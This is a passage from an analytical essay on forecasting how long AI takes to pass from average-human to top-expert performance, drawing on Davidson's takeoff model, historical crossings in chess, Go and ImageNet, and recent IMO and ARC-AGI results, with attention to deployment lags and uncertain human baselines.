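Assume that each task has a width of 1.5 OOMs and that the tasks' entry points are spread over 4 OOMs. If only training compute grows, at 0.65 OOMs a year, one task takes 2.3 years and the whole set takes 8.5 years. If algorithmic progress is included, the rate rises to 1.15 OOMs a year, and the times fall to 1.3 and 4.8 years. The table shows five evenly spaced tasks at the faster rate.

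| Task | Entry point | AI matches the average human | AI matches the top experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 OOMs | at the start | after 1.3 years |
| Second | 1 OOM | after 0.9 years | after 2.2 years |
| Third | 2 OOMs | after 1.7 years | after 3.0 years |
| Fourth | 3 OOMs | after 2.6 years | after 3.9 years |
| Fifth | 4 OOMs | after 3.5 years | after 4.8 years |

By the time AI matches the average human at the fifth task, it has already passed the best experts at the first three, so it is never within the human range on all five at once. Whenever S is larger than W, there is a period when AI is better than every expert at one task but worse than the average person at another. Here that period lasts 2.2 years.

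W in this formula has to describe a single task. Greenblatt's 4.2 OOMs come from whole exams and contests that mix several kinds of question, so that figure already includes some of the spread between them. Adding the full S would count that part twice. If widths differ between tasks, the span runs from the lowest entry point to the highest exit point. The task that AI finishes last may then be a wide one that it entered early.

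A longer span is also more likely to include a slowdown in compute growth. If growth drops to 0.45 OOMs a year in January 2031, as in the earlier example, the same set of tasks takes 9.1 years from a start in January 2029, almost twice as long as without the slowdown.

### The rising tide and the effective FLOP gap

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictured human abilities as a landscape that advancing computers slowly flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. A task's height has little to do with how hard people find it. People are strong at tasks that long mattered for survival and weak at tasks far removed from survival, which is why computers overtook them at arithmetic first.

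Davidson uses the same picture to explain his effective FLOP gap. If the area of each patch of land is proportional to the economic value of the task it represents, the gap is the extra effective compute needed to raise the water from covering 20% of the land to covering all of it. A task counts as covered when AI can "readily" perform it, by which he means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows, and could finish both within a year if they made it a priority.

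Each task in this scheme has one threshold instead of a lower and an upper end, so the gap is closer to S than to S + W. The gap also leaves out the easiest fifth of tasks. It covers the whole economy, and the spread within one profession is probably smaller because its tasks vary less.

### How far apart the tasks are

Davidson expects a wide spread because AI has strong advantages at some tasks. Some tasks resemble the text developers train AI on, or come with plentiful examples. Others benefit from memory or unbroken attention. In others, checking an answer is much easier than finding it, which helps in training. Tasks also differ in how reliable AI must be, with driving demanding far more reliability than drafting an email.

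For a numerical estimate, he uses *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020), which projects how larger models would score on benchmarks from the results of eight models of different sizes in the GPT-3 paper. If scores rise in a straight line, the last benchmark to pass 90% needs about 4 OOMs more training compute than the first. If they follow an S-shaped curve, it needs about 5 OOMs more.

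Davidson adjusts this estimate to about 4 OOMs by leaving out text completion, which is nearly the same as the models' training task. Accounting for more efficient, Chinchilla-style scaling brings it to about 3. He then adds 2 OOMs because paid work varies much more than benchmarks, which researchers choose to be neither trivial nor hopeless for current models. This gives a best guess of 5 OOMs, with 8 plausible. The 2-OOM addition is a guess, and it is larger than the entire 1.5-OOM range of the task in the example.

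Differences in training method could widen the spread further. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was similar in size to GPT-1 (139 million parameters versus 117 million) but took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, some 4 OOMs more. It learned by reinforcement, from long games and noisy data. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and others only need training like GPT-1's, this difference adds to the spread among language tasks. The reviewer of Davidson's report points out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the two could total more than 8 OOMs, if tasks at both extremes have economic value.

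A similar argument concerns how long a model must act before its developer can tell whether a change helped. If the easiest tasks need one second and the hardest need a year, the hardest need 30 million times as much experience, or 7.5 OOMs more. Davidson thinks the real gap is smaller, but still more than 5 OOMs. He puts little weight on the argument because researchers dispute whether this length of time is a useful concept.

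The *Takeoff speeds report* combines these with other kinds of evidence and scores each for importance from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to judge a change to the model | over 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences between domains | about 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | about 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | about 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size among people | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
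| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller | 4 |

He bases his best guess of 4 OOMs for the spread, and his range of 1 to 8, on this evidence. With a width of 1.5 OOMs and growth of 1.15 OOMs a year, the total span is 2.2 years if the spread is 1 OOM and 8.3 years if it is 8.

The guess also depends on how much compute the most demanding task needs. If AI could do everything after a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, Davidson would expect a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs. If it needed 10³⁸ FLOP or more, he would expect 5 to 6. If algorithms have improved by 0.5 OOMs a year since 2020, GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP is equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. AI still fails at many cognitive tasks, so the 10³⁰ FLOP case, with its narrower gap, now looks unlikely.

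### What one domain can show about many

The reviewer objects most strongly to the third row of that table. Davidson had asked how much better models become within one domain as compute grows. GPT-3 used about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-2, and he roughly estimated that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them. That makes 5 OOMs, which he lowered to 4 to account for better scaling. He also used the width of the human range in Go.

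The reviewer thinks this is the wrong kind of evidence. AI has crossed the whole human range in some domains and has hardly entered it in others, so the width of one domain reveals little about the distance between domains. It can overestimate that distance, because the range of Go players includes amateurs whom nobody would pay, and because much of their spread comes from practice and motivation. It can also be an underestimate, because it doesn't account for how much harder some domains are for AI than others.

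Davidson partly agrees, and treats the width of one domain as a low-end estimate. This addresses the complaint that the width is too small, but not the complaint that it may be too large, because a range that includes many unpaid amateurs is not a lower bound on a gap between paid tasks. His alternative starting point for Go, just below professional level, avoids this problem for that one game.

The reviewer accepts IQ as a loose lower bound because it is general and practice changes it little. They suggest a chart that plots the minimum IQ a task requires against the task's relative difficulty for machines. Automation has to move from the bottom left corner to the top right, which takes longer than moving along the IQ axis alone. The formula for the total span allows for this extra time by adding S to W.

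Comparing brain sizes leaves out the second axis for a similar reason. A chimpanzee's brain does about a third as much computation as a human's, and Davidson estimates a gap of only 1 to 2 OOMs from this comparison. But primates all think in much the same way, so the reviewer would expect that if a primate brain kept growing, it would overtake people at nearly everything within about a doubling. AI has a different design, so it should overtake people at different times for different skills.

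Davidson and the reviewer also disagree about how to combine the evidence. Weighting the five numerical estimates by Davidson's scores gives an average of 4.2 OOMs, close to his overall guess. The reviewer argues that most of these estimates are lower bounds, and that the largest lower bound is the one to use. On that rule S is at least 5, and the example set of tasks takes 5.7 years instead of 4.8. The reviewer's argument is stronger, because if one line of evidence shows that a gap is at least 5 OOMs, another showing that it is at least 2 gives no reason to lower the estimate.

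### Why jobs might fall almost together

Davidson's main reason for a smaller gap is that companies may find it hard to automate only part of a job. An AI that can write a presentation from a well-formatted plan saves little work if someone has to prepare the plan in that format. Companies may then wait to use AI until it can do nearly the whole job.

He illustrates this with a toy model. There are 100 basic tasks, and each job needs 90 of them, so jobs overlap heavily. AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, and a company can only start using it in a job once it has mastered 80 of that job's 90. On average, AI reaches that point after learning 89 of the 100 tasks, and it masters all 90 after learning almost all 100.

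If the 100 tasks are evenly spaced over 4 OOMs, those last 11 span 0.44 OOMs. At 1.15 OOMs a year, AI masters the basic tasks over three and a half years, but every job goes from untouched to fully automated in about the last five months. Someone who watched only employment would see a far more sudden change than someone who tested the AI.

The result depends on the threshold of 80 of the 90. If companies can start using AI after 45 of the 90, the period grows to about two years. Davidson adds that companies would have time to rearrange work around partial automation if a crossing took decades, but his model produces crossings of less than 20 years even for large gaps.

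The reviewer would prefer to model these difficulties as delays in deployment, because a delay and a smaller gap can produce quite different dynamics even if both shorten the takeoff. This is the better choice for forecasting capability, since S should describe what AI can do, with deployment lag added separately.

### Uneven ability in AI research

Current AI agents become useful for some parts of a job long before they can do the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

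Agents are also improving quickly at longer tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, in the same study, unaided success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

We can use these trends to roughly convert the gap between 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for serving models into time. If agents keep improving at the same pace in log-odds, they would need another 13 to 16 months to serve models as reliably as they now monitor training runs. At 1.15 OOMs a year, that is a spread of 1.3 to 1.6 OOMs. If progress in 2026 ran at twice the usual rate, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the spread is twice as large.

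This is only an order-of-magnitude check. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and succeeding without help doesn't mean matching an average or expert researcher. Still, two tasks in one profession already seem to be at least an order of magnitude apart, and neither is likely to be the hardest.

The ability to choose what to work on may come later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. Plans are short, so their small share of the text is weak evidence that agents can't plan. A clearer sign is that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks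 that agents completed successfully.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) also finds that frontier agents perform poorly on open-ended research questions. It does not settle whether AI needs to be good at such research to accelerate its own development.

Progress may also have sped up on some tasks but not others, in which case a single growth rate no longer fits them all. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress in programming and mathematics since reasoning models appeared in 2024, and suggests that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If effective growth doubled to 2.3 OOMs a year for checkable tasks only, the first task in the example would take eight months instead of 16, but the date of the last crossing would stay the same.

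Whether AI masters AI research early or late matters for every other profession. The reviewer sees arguments for both. Research needs deep understanding and creativity, which suggests AI will master it late. But much of the work is programming, which computers can often check automatically. Benchmarks also make progress measurable, and few tasks require robots or a reorganised workplace.

Suppose AI makes algorithms improve five times as fast once it matches the best AI researchers, and adds nothing before then. If AI research is the first of the five tasks, the remaining 4 OOMs are covered at 3.15 OOMs a year, and the whole set takes 2.6 years. If AI research is the last, the set still takes 4.8 years. OpenAI's results suggest that AI will match the best researchers early in some parts of AI research and late in others, which puts the answer somewhere between 2.6 and 4.8 years.

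### First task, median task or last task

A forecast for a range of skills should specify whether it is for the first task on which AI passes top experts or a later one. The first task is a poor choice for nearly every purpose, because AI can pass every expert at one narrow skill without changing much else, as calculators did at arithmetic decades ago.

The median task is the best measure of how long AI stays between average and expert level at a typical skill. In the example, AI enters the human range in the median task after 1.7 years and leaves it after 3.0, so the crossing takes 1.3 years. The spread affects when this crossing happens but not how long it takes, unless growth changes in the meantime.

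Full automation depends on the last task AI learns to do, because a company needs people until AI can do everything. OpenAI expects that the hardest tasks to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Davidson's simulated takeoff, which lasts about three years, also ends only when AI can do every task.

But the date when AI crosses the last task depends on a single outlier. If one task in the profession lies 4 OOMs beyond the others, the total span rises from 4.8 years to 8.3, even if that task is only 1% of the work. The date also moves later as forecasters divide a job into finer tasks, since a longer list is more likely to contain something very hard for AI. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which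 makes the last crossing difficult to date even after it happens.

AI may outperform the best professionals overall without matching them at every task. The reviewer compares this to people, who are slower than cheetahs but make up for it with ingenuity. An AI that plans badly but runs a thousand good experiments a day might still produce better research than any human team.

The time AI takes to master a fixed share of tasks is a steadier measure than the time it takes to master all of them, because one extreme outlier barely changes it. If tasks are spread evenly over 4 OOMs, AI takes 4.1 years to go from matching the average human at 10% of them to matching top experts at 90%. A forecaster using these numbers would report 1.3 years for the median task and 4.1 years for most of the profession, and would give the date for the last task separately, with a much wider range.

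## Checking the forecast against observed crossing times

AI has crossed the human range in several games and tests, so forecasters can compare the formula with how long those crossings took. With compute and algorithms together growing at 1.15 OOMs a year, the formula gives 1.7 years for a human range 2 OOMs wide. Some older crossings took decades, and some recent ones seem to have taken only months.

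| Skill | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human player, 2017 | over 30 |
| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet image recognition | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

### Where the historical dates come from

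The chess dates are from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In a diagram, Moravec puts a 1957 program at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, but he gives no source. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above both Garry Kasparov's 2,851 and the 2,882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match does not establish a higher rating. Using that match as the end date would shorten the crossing from 49 years to 40.

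The forecasts start from the average human, who is stronger than a beginner. AI Impacts cites 1,500 Elo for an average player, and its wiki reports that chess programs gained around 50 Elo a year over four decades. At that rate, programs would take 28 years to go from the average player's rating to Carlsen's record. A straight line between the ratings of the 1957 program and Rybka gives 33 years, so about 30 years is a fair estimate.

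AI Impacts could establish only that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987, because early programs rarely played in tournaments and had no ratings. The end date is firmer, since AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and DeepMind's October version won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts. The University of Alberta's Loki played "better than average" in 1997, and its Cepheus became unbeatable in 2015. But Polaris, which Alberta built in 2007, beat a team of six professionals. If beating professionals counts as reaching top expert level, the crossing took about 10 years instead of 18.

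ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the test allows five guesses at what each one shows. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the neural network AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, lower than the 19% of the median untrained volunteer. A network from 2015 had an error rate of 4.5%, just below the 5.1% of a person who had practised on a few hundred images.

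All four rows describe crossings that AI has completed, which makes the typical crossing look shorter than it is. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that programs took 14 years to go from beginner to average at summarising text and had not reached the top of the range when the project ended.

### Why the old crossings took so long

Computing power used to grow much more slowly. If it doubles every two years, it grows by 0.15 OOMs a year, and a 2-OOM crossing takes 13 years from compute alone instead of 3.1. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010. At that rate, the same crossing would take about 12 years.

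Slow growth explains only part of the 30 years in chess. At 0.15 OOMs a year, hardware improved by 4.5 OOMs over that time. AI Impacts reports that in chess and several other fields, algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much progress as hardware. Together, hardware and algorithms added 6.8 to 9 OOMs of effective compute, far more than the 2-OOM width for Go.

At today's 1.15 OOMs a year, a range that wide would take 6 to 8 years to cross. Chess took about 17 times as long as the 1.7-year forecast because effective compute grew four to five times more slowly and the range was three to five times wider. This comparison is rough. The chess programs of the time mostly searched through possible moves during play and needed little or no training, so their OOMs measure the speed of their hardware rather than training compute.

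Early Go programs also had a wider range to cross than AlphaGo Zero did. Hardware improved by about 3.5 OOMs between 1987 and 2010, at the same slow rate, yet no program in 2010 was close to the best players. AlphaGo Zero needed only 1.2 to 2.8 OOMs to go from intermediate amateur to the world's best. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that it started from completely random play and later beat an earlier champion-beating version by 100 games to 0. Measuring only that run would give a crossing time of days, but the field had already spent decades in the human range.

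Newer algorithms can widen the range. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) compared his program KataGo with the older Leela Zero. KataGo needed 30 to 100 times less compute to reach moderate to strong amateur level, but only about 5 times less to reach the level of a strong professional or slightly better, so its range between the two levels was 0.8 to 1.3 OOMs wider.

ImageNet is the best historical test of the formula, because researchers have measured both growth rates for roughly the right period. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of ordinary-sized models grew by 0.6 OOMs a year from 2010 to 2022. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 0.23 OOMs a year. At the combined 0.83 OOMs a year, crossing the reference widths of 1.5, 2 and 4.2 OOMs would take 1.8, 2.4 and 5.1 years.

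The actual crossing took 3 years, which implies a width of 2.5 OOMs. This supports the formula only moderately. Few people practise sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so the top of this range is much less demanding than the top of a profession.

### Mathematics and programming contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with a maximum score of 42. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI model to score 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

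InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants achieved one. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. RedNote said the rules forbade any human help and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions.

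Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM predicts a gain of 1.4 SDs a year. About a tenth of contestants win gold, so the 2025 models were roughly 1.3 SDs above the average contestant. The seven perfect scorers in 2026 were at least 2.3 SDs above the average. AI therefore gained about 1 SD in a year, possibly more, because scores are capped at 42.

This covers only the upper part of a crossing, because AI had passed the average contestant before July 2025. The best contestants are also teenagers, not the world's best mathematicians. These scores don't test the compute width directly, because the companies have not published how much compute they used. RedNote's model was the lightest in its family, so a perfect score apparently did not require an unusually large model.

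Progress in competitive programming was faster than the forecast. Redwood Research found that o3 was 2 SDs above o1-preview on Codeforces. At Greenblatt's rate, a gain of that size requires 1.7 OOMs of effective compute, which would take 17 months at 1.15 OOMs a year. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 seven months later, in April 2025.

The likely reason is OpenAI's rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. The formula would not have included this unless the forecaster had counted it as a one-off gain. Even so, 2 SDs is less than half of the 5 SDs between the median member of a large profession and the best.

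### ARC-AGI-3

The nonprofit ARC Prize designs reasoning tests that people find easy and AI finds hard. Its third test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26% at launch on 25 March.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
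|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry between moves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% score, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

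AI went from under 1% to almost 100% in just over five months on the adapted setup, but had still not reached 100% after eight months on the standard one. The choice of setup had also affected earlier results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official environment, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI said that with its own settings, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30%.

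The scoring also makes the rise look more sudden. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline. The score depends on the square of the ratio of baseline actions to the player's actions, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A model that finishes every level with ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore scores only 1%, about the same as one that can hardly play.

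More importantly, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* defines 100% as matching the median human player on every level, counting only players who completed the level, which is not the level of a top expert. People succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games.

On ARC-AGI-3, AI therefore rose from far below people to at least the level of a typical successful player. T = W / (g + a) describes the next stretch, from average to expert, so these five months don't test it. The test also provides little information about how far AI has gone since. *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, objects that the scoring prevents measurement of superhuman performance. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, but its total score could not exceed 100%.

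Short crossings are common on such tests partly because of how researchers choose the tests. A new benchmark is usually too hard for current models, and as Ho and colleagues note, most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Researchers then replace them, so a series of such tests shows many fast rises but cannot show a crossing that takes ten years.

### Deployment lag

Public dates lag behind the capability itself, but only the difference between the lags at the two ends of the human range affects the observed crossing time:

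observed T = true T + lag at the top − lag at the bottom

For example, suppose the public learns 3 months late that AI has matched average humans, and 9 months late that it has matched top experts. The observed crossing is then 6 months too long, so a 1.7-year crossing looks like 2.2 years. The same error would hardly change a 30-year crossing in chess. Davidson leaves such lags out of his simulation, so anyone comparing his results with public dates has to allow for them.

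Using release dates instead of announcement dates can more than double the measured time between two models. OpenAI announced and released o1-preview on the same day, but it announced o3 and its Codeforces results in December 2024, four months before releasing the model. The gain of 2 SDs from o1-preview to o3 therefore took just over three months by announcement date and seven months by release date.

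Late testing adds another delay. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's list still shows none, although Fable 5 dates from June. Another model may therefore have been capable of a high score before September without anyone testing it. Yearly contests have a similar problem. The IMO results show only that AI became capable of a perfect score between July 2025 and July 2026.

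Restricted access can prevent measurement altogether. IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match, so nobody could play enough games against it to establish a rating. RedNote's model was still in beta when it took the IMO, and outsiders had to rely on the contest result until the company released it more widely.

The lag can also be shorter at the top, because developers like to announce records and often enter unreleased models in famous contests. They have less reason to publicise when a model reaches the human average, which makes the crossing look shorter. A forecaster can avoid much of the distortion by using the same kind of date at both ends, preferably the date the developer finished training the model.

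### Uncertain human baselines

Errors in measuring human skill also change the forecast. If a forecaster places the average human 0.5 SDs too low, the width is too large by 0.5 / 1.2, or about 0.4 OOMs. That adds about 0.4 years to the forecast crossing time if both compute and algorithms are growing, or 0.6 years if only compute is. Placing the top expert 0.5 SDs too low as well would cancel the error, at least if compute raises skill at the same rate throughout the range.

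For ImageNet, the lower baseline is the median of five volunteers, whose error rates ranged from 11% to 26%. The best AI system reached 26% in 2011, but none reached 11% until after 2012. The crossing took from one to four years, depending on which volunteer counts as typical. AI Impacts also warns that the volunteers were not a random sample and had no time limit, so their scores partly reflect their patience.

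The upper baseline is the error rate of the better of only two trained annotators, measured on 1,500 test images. Given sampling error, that person's true error rate could be anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%. Networks' error rates fell through this whole range between 2014 and the end of 2015, so sampling error moves the end date by about a year at most. A more talented annotator could have moved it further.

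Human and computer chess ratings come from different pools of players. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* notes that the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose list includes Rybka, rates programs by having them play one another on standard hardware. Human ratings come from games between people, so 2,900 may not mean the same strength on both scales. If programs gain 50 Elo a year, a mismatch of 100 points would move the end of the crossing by two years.

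Exam percentiles depend on who else sat the exam. OpenAI said GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated American bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, argued that this comparison used a sitting where many of the candidates had failed before, and put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. The two percentiles are about 1 SD apart, which is equivalent to 0.8 OOMs, or 0.7 years at 1.15 OOMs a year. Greenblatt did not use the bar exam, but his SDs come from percentiles on similar tests.

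The human score on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first benchmark, depends heavily on how it is defined. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks. But 1,729 crowd workers averaged 64% on a set of public tasks, according to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

The post finds a larger problem with the second test, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize lists the human score as 100% because at least two people solved each task, but the average participant solved at most 53%. AI scores were negligible in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 got 3.0%, which *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats as little more than noise. GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% in December 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026. AI has still not matched the listed human score, though it matched the average participant almost a year ago.

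The 53% may be too low, because the participants had little reason to persist. ARC Prize paid them a fee for attending and $5 for each task they solved in 90 minutes. According to the post, they could earn the most by skipping hard tasks. If they had tried harder and averaged 70%, AI would have passed the average later, and the time from there to the best human score would have looked shorter.

The human baseline can also change after a test is released. ARC Prize first compared AI on ARC-AGI-3 with the second-best human player, then switched to the median player to reduce the effect of luck. It says its scoring changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but a larger revision could move AI above or below the human baseline without any change in the AI.

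### How the errors combine

Let r be the growth rate of effective compute, so that T = W / r, and let σ be the standard error of each quantity. If the errors in W and r are small and independent, the relative error in T is:

σ_T / T ≈ √[(σ_W / W)² + (σ_r / r)²]

If the width has an error of 25% and the growth rate an error of 20%, the error in T is 32%, or about 0.6 years on a crossing of 1.7 years. Uncertainty in the difference in lags combines with this error in the same way, as the square root of the sum of squares. An uncertainty of three months in that difference raises the total only from 0.56 to 0.61 years.

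The actual uncertainties are too large for this approximation, so factors work better. Davidson's unrounded width for Go, 1.2 to 2.8 OOMs, is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If algorithms add between 0.2 and 1.0 OOMs a year, r is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. Combining the logarithms of these factors by the same rule gives a combined factor of 1.7, so a forecast of 1.7 years means roughly 1 to 3 years.

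Even that range may be too narrow. Epoch AI found estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. With training compute growing as before, a 2-OOM crossing would take 2.9 years at the lowest estimate and 0.6 years at the highest.

The formula also assumes that the errors in W and r are unrelated, which is false if a forecaster calculates W by multiplying an observed crossing time by r. Dividing W by the same r then returns the observed time, however wrong r is. The ImageNet width of 2.5 OOMs comes from such a calculation, so it is not independent evidence that ImageNet took 3 years.

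Before comparing a claimed crossing time with a forecast, it is worth checking the following:

- Who represents the average human and the top expert, how many people the testers measured, and whether those people had a reason to try.
- Whether AI began at the level of the average human or far below it.
- Whether both dates refer to the same event, such as the end of training or a public release.
- Whether the test, scoring and tools stayed the same throughout.
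- Whether the test has a ceiling below the level of the best experts.
- How fast compute and algorithms were growing at the time, and whether a one-off jump or new method covered part of the range.

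## Whether a crossing of a few years supports the village-idiot-to-Einstein argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny. His original essay gave no figures for computing power or time, so a forecast that AI will take one to three years to pass from average human to top expert is relevant to only some versions of the claim.

### The argument and an inference added to it

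In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky says people usually picture intelligence as a scale from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top, because in everyday life they deal only with other humans. He redraws the scale with a mouse and a chimpanzee on the left, the idiot and Einstein close together a little further along, and a line that continues far to the right.

Yudkowsky's reason is that all humans share a brain design. The idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's advantage may come from minor genetic differences, or "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain design is much further from either of theirs. Yudkowsky also sees no reason to treat Einstein as the upper limit of intelligence. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and arguing over meat, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit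 numbers. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the diagram in 2006, told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

Other people concluded that AI would pass quickly through the human range. Katja Grace of AI Impacts set out their reasoning in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) in order to reject it. On this argument, human brains are almost identical, so the human range must be narrow, and AI will cross it almost immediately rather than spend years being employable but limited. This requires a premise that is not in the essay, that developers improve AI by the same sort of change that separates one person from another.

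### Why similar brains show little

Grace's main objection is that the cleverest people may just have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one takes an afternoon because almost all the design work is already done. Someone who is building a first car from scratch, and has just matched the speed of the broken ones, may still need two centuries to match the fast ones. She adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the performance of a dead brain long ago and did not then quickly reach that of a living one.

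Her other argument comes from genetics. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them. If many of these mutations impair thinking, the balance between the two processes will always leave some people much cleverer than others, however hard it is to design a better brain. The spread among people is therefore little guide to how hard it is to improve an AI.

One of Grace's readers suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace replied that the best existing AI is by definition the best design anyone has, so developers are unlikely to have a good design that only needs repair. The reader's idea has held up better than she expected, because developers have improved AI for years by enlarging networks of much the same kind. But this takes far more than a quick repair, since crossing a range 2 OOMs wide takes 100 times the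 compute.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also disputes that the human range is narrow. It cites a 1957 finding that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Computers took around forty years to go from respectable amateur to world class at checkers, and decades at chess and Go. The fastest runners cover a mile four times as fast as mediocre ones, even though their bodies have nearly the same design.

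These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than about people. Reproducing a tenfold difference in output may not take ten times the compute, and a score of zero on a very hard test is little indication of how far someone is from solving a problem. AI Impacts acknowledges that training and non-cognitive skills may explain part of the difference. More importantly, it concludes that the similarity of human brains is little guide to the pace of AI progress in either direction. That weakens the case for the 1.5-OOM reference width, which comes from brain size. The other two widths come from the performance of AI systems, so they do not depend on why people differ.

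A "tiny" gap can mean that the human range is a small part of AI's path, that AI crosses it quickly, or that there is far more room above Einstein than below him.

### A small part of AI's path

At the pace Sevilla and colleagues found, training compute grew by 10 OOMs between 1952 and 2010. Since then, the largest runs have grown by about 0.7 OOMs a year, adding roughly 11 more. The total is roughly 21 OOMs in 75 years.

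| Compute width | Share of 21 OOMs | Share of 75 years, compute only | Share of 75 years, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 OOMs | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 4.2 OOMs | 20% | 9% | 5% |

A crossing of one to three years is 1 to 4% of the 75 years. The shares of time are smaller than the shares of compute because growth has sped up:

share of time = share of path × (average growth rate / current growth rate)

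Training compute has grown by an average of 0.28 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year since the early 1950s, and now grows by about 0.65. The 2 OOMs between average human and top expert make up 10% of the path, but because growth is now faster, crossing them takes only about 4% of the time. Better algorithms reduce this to 2%.

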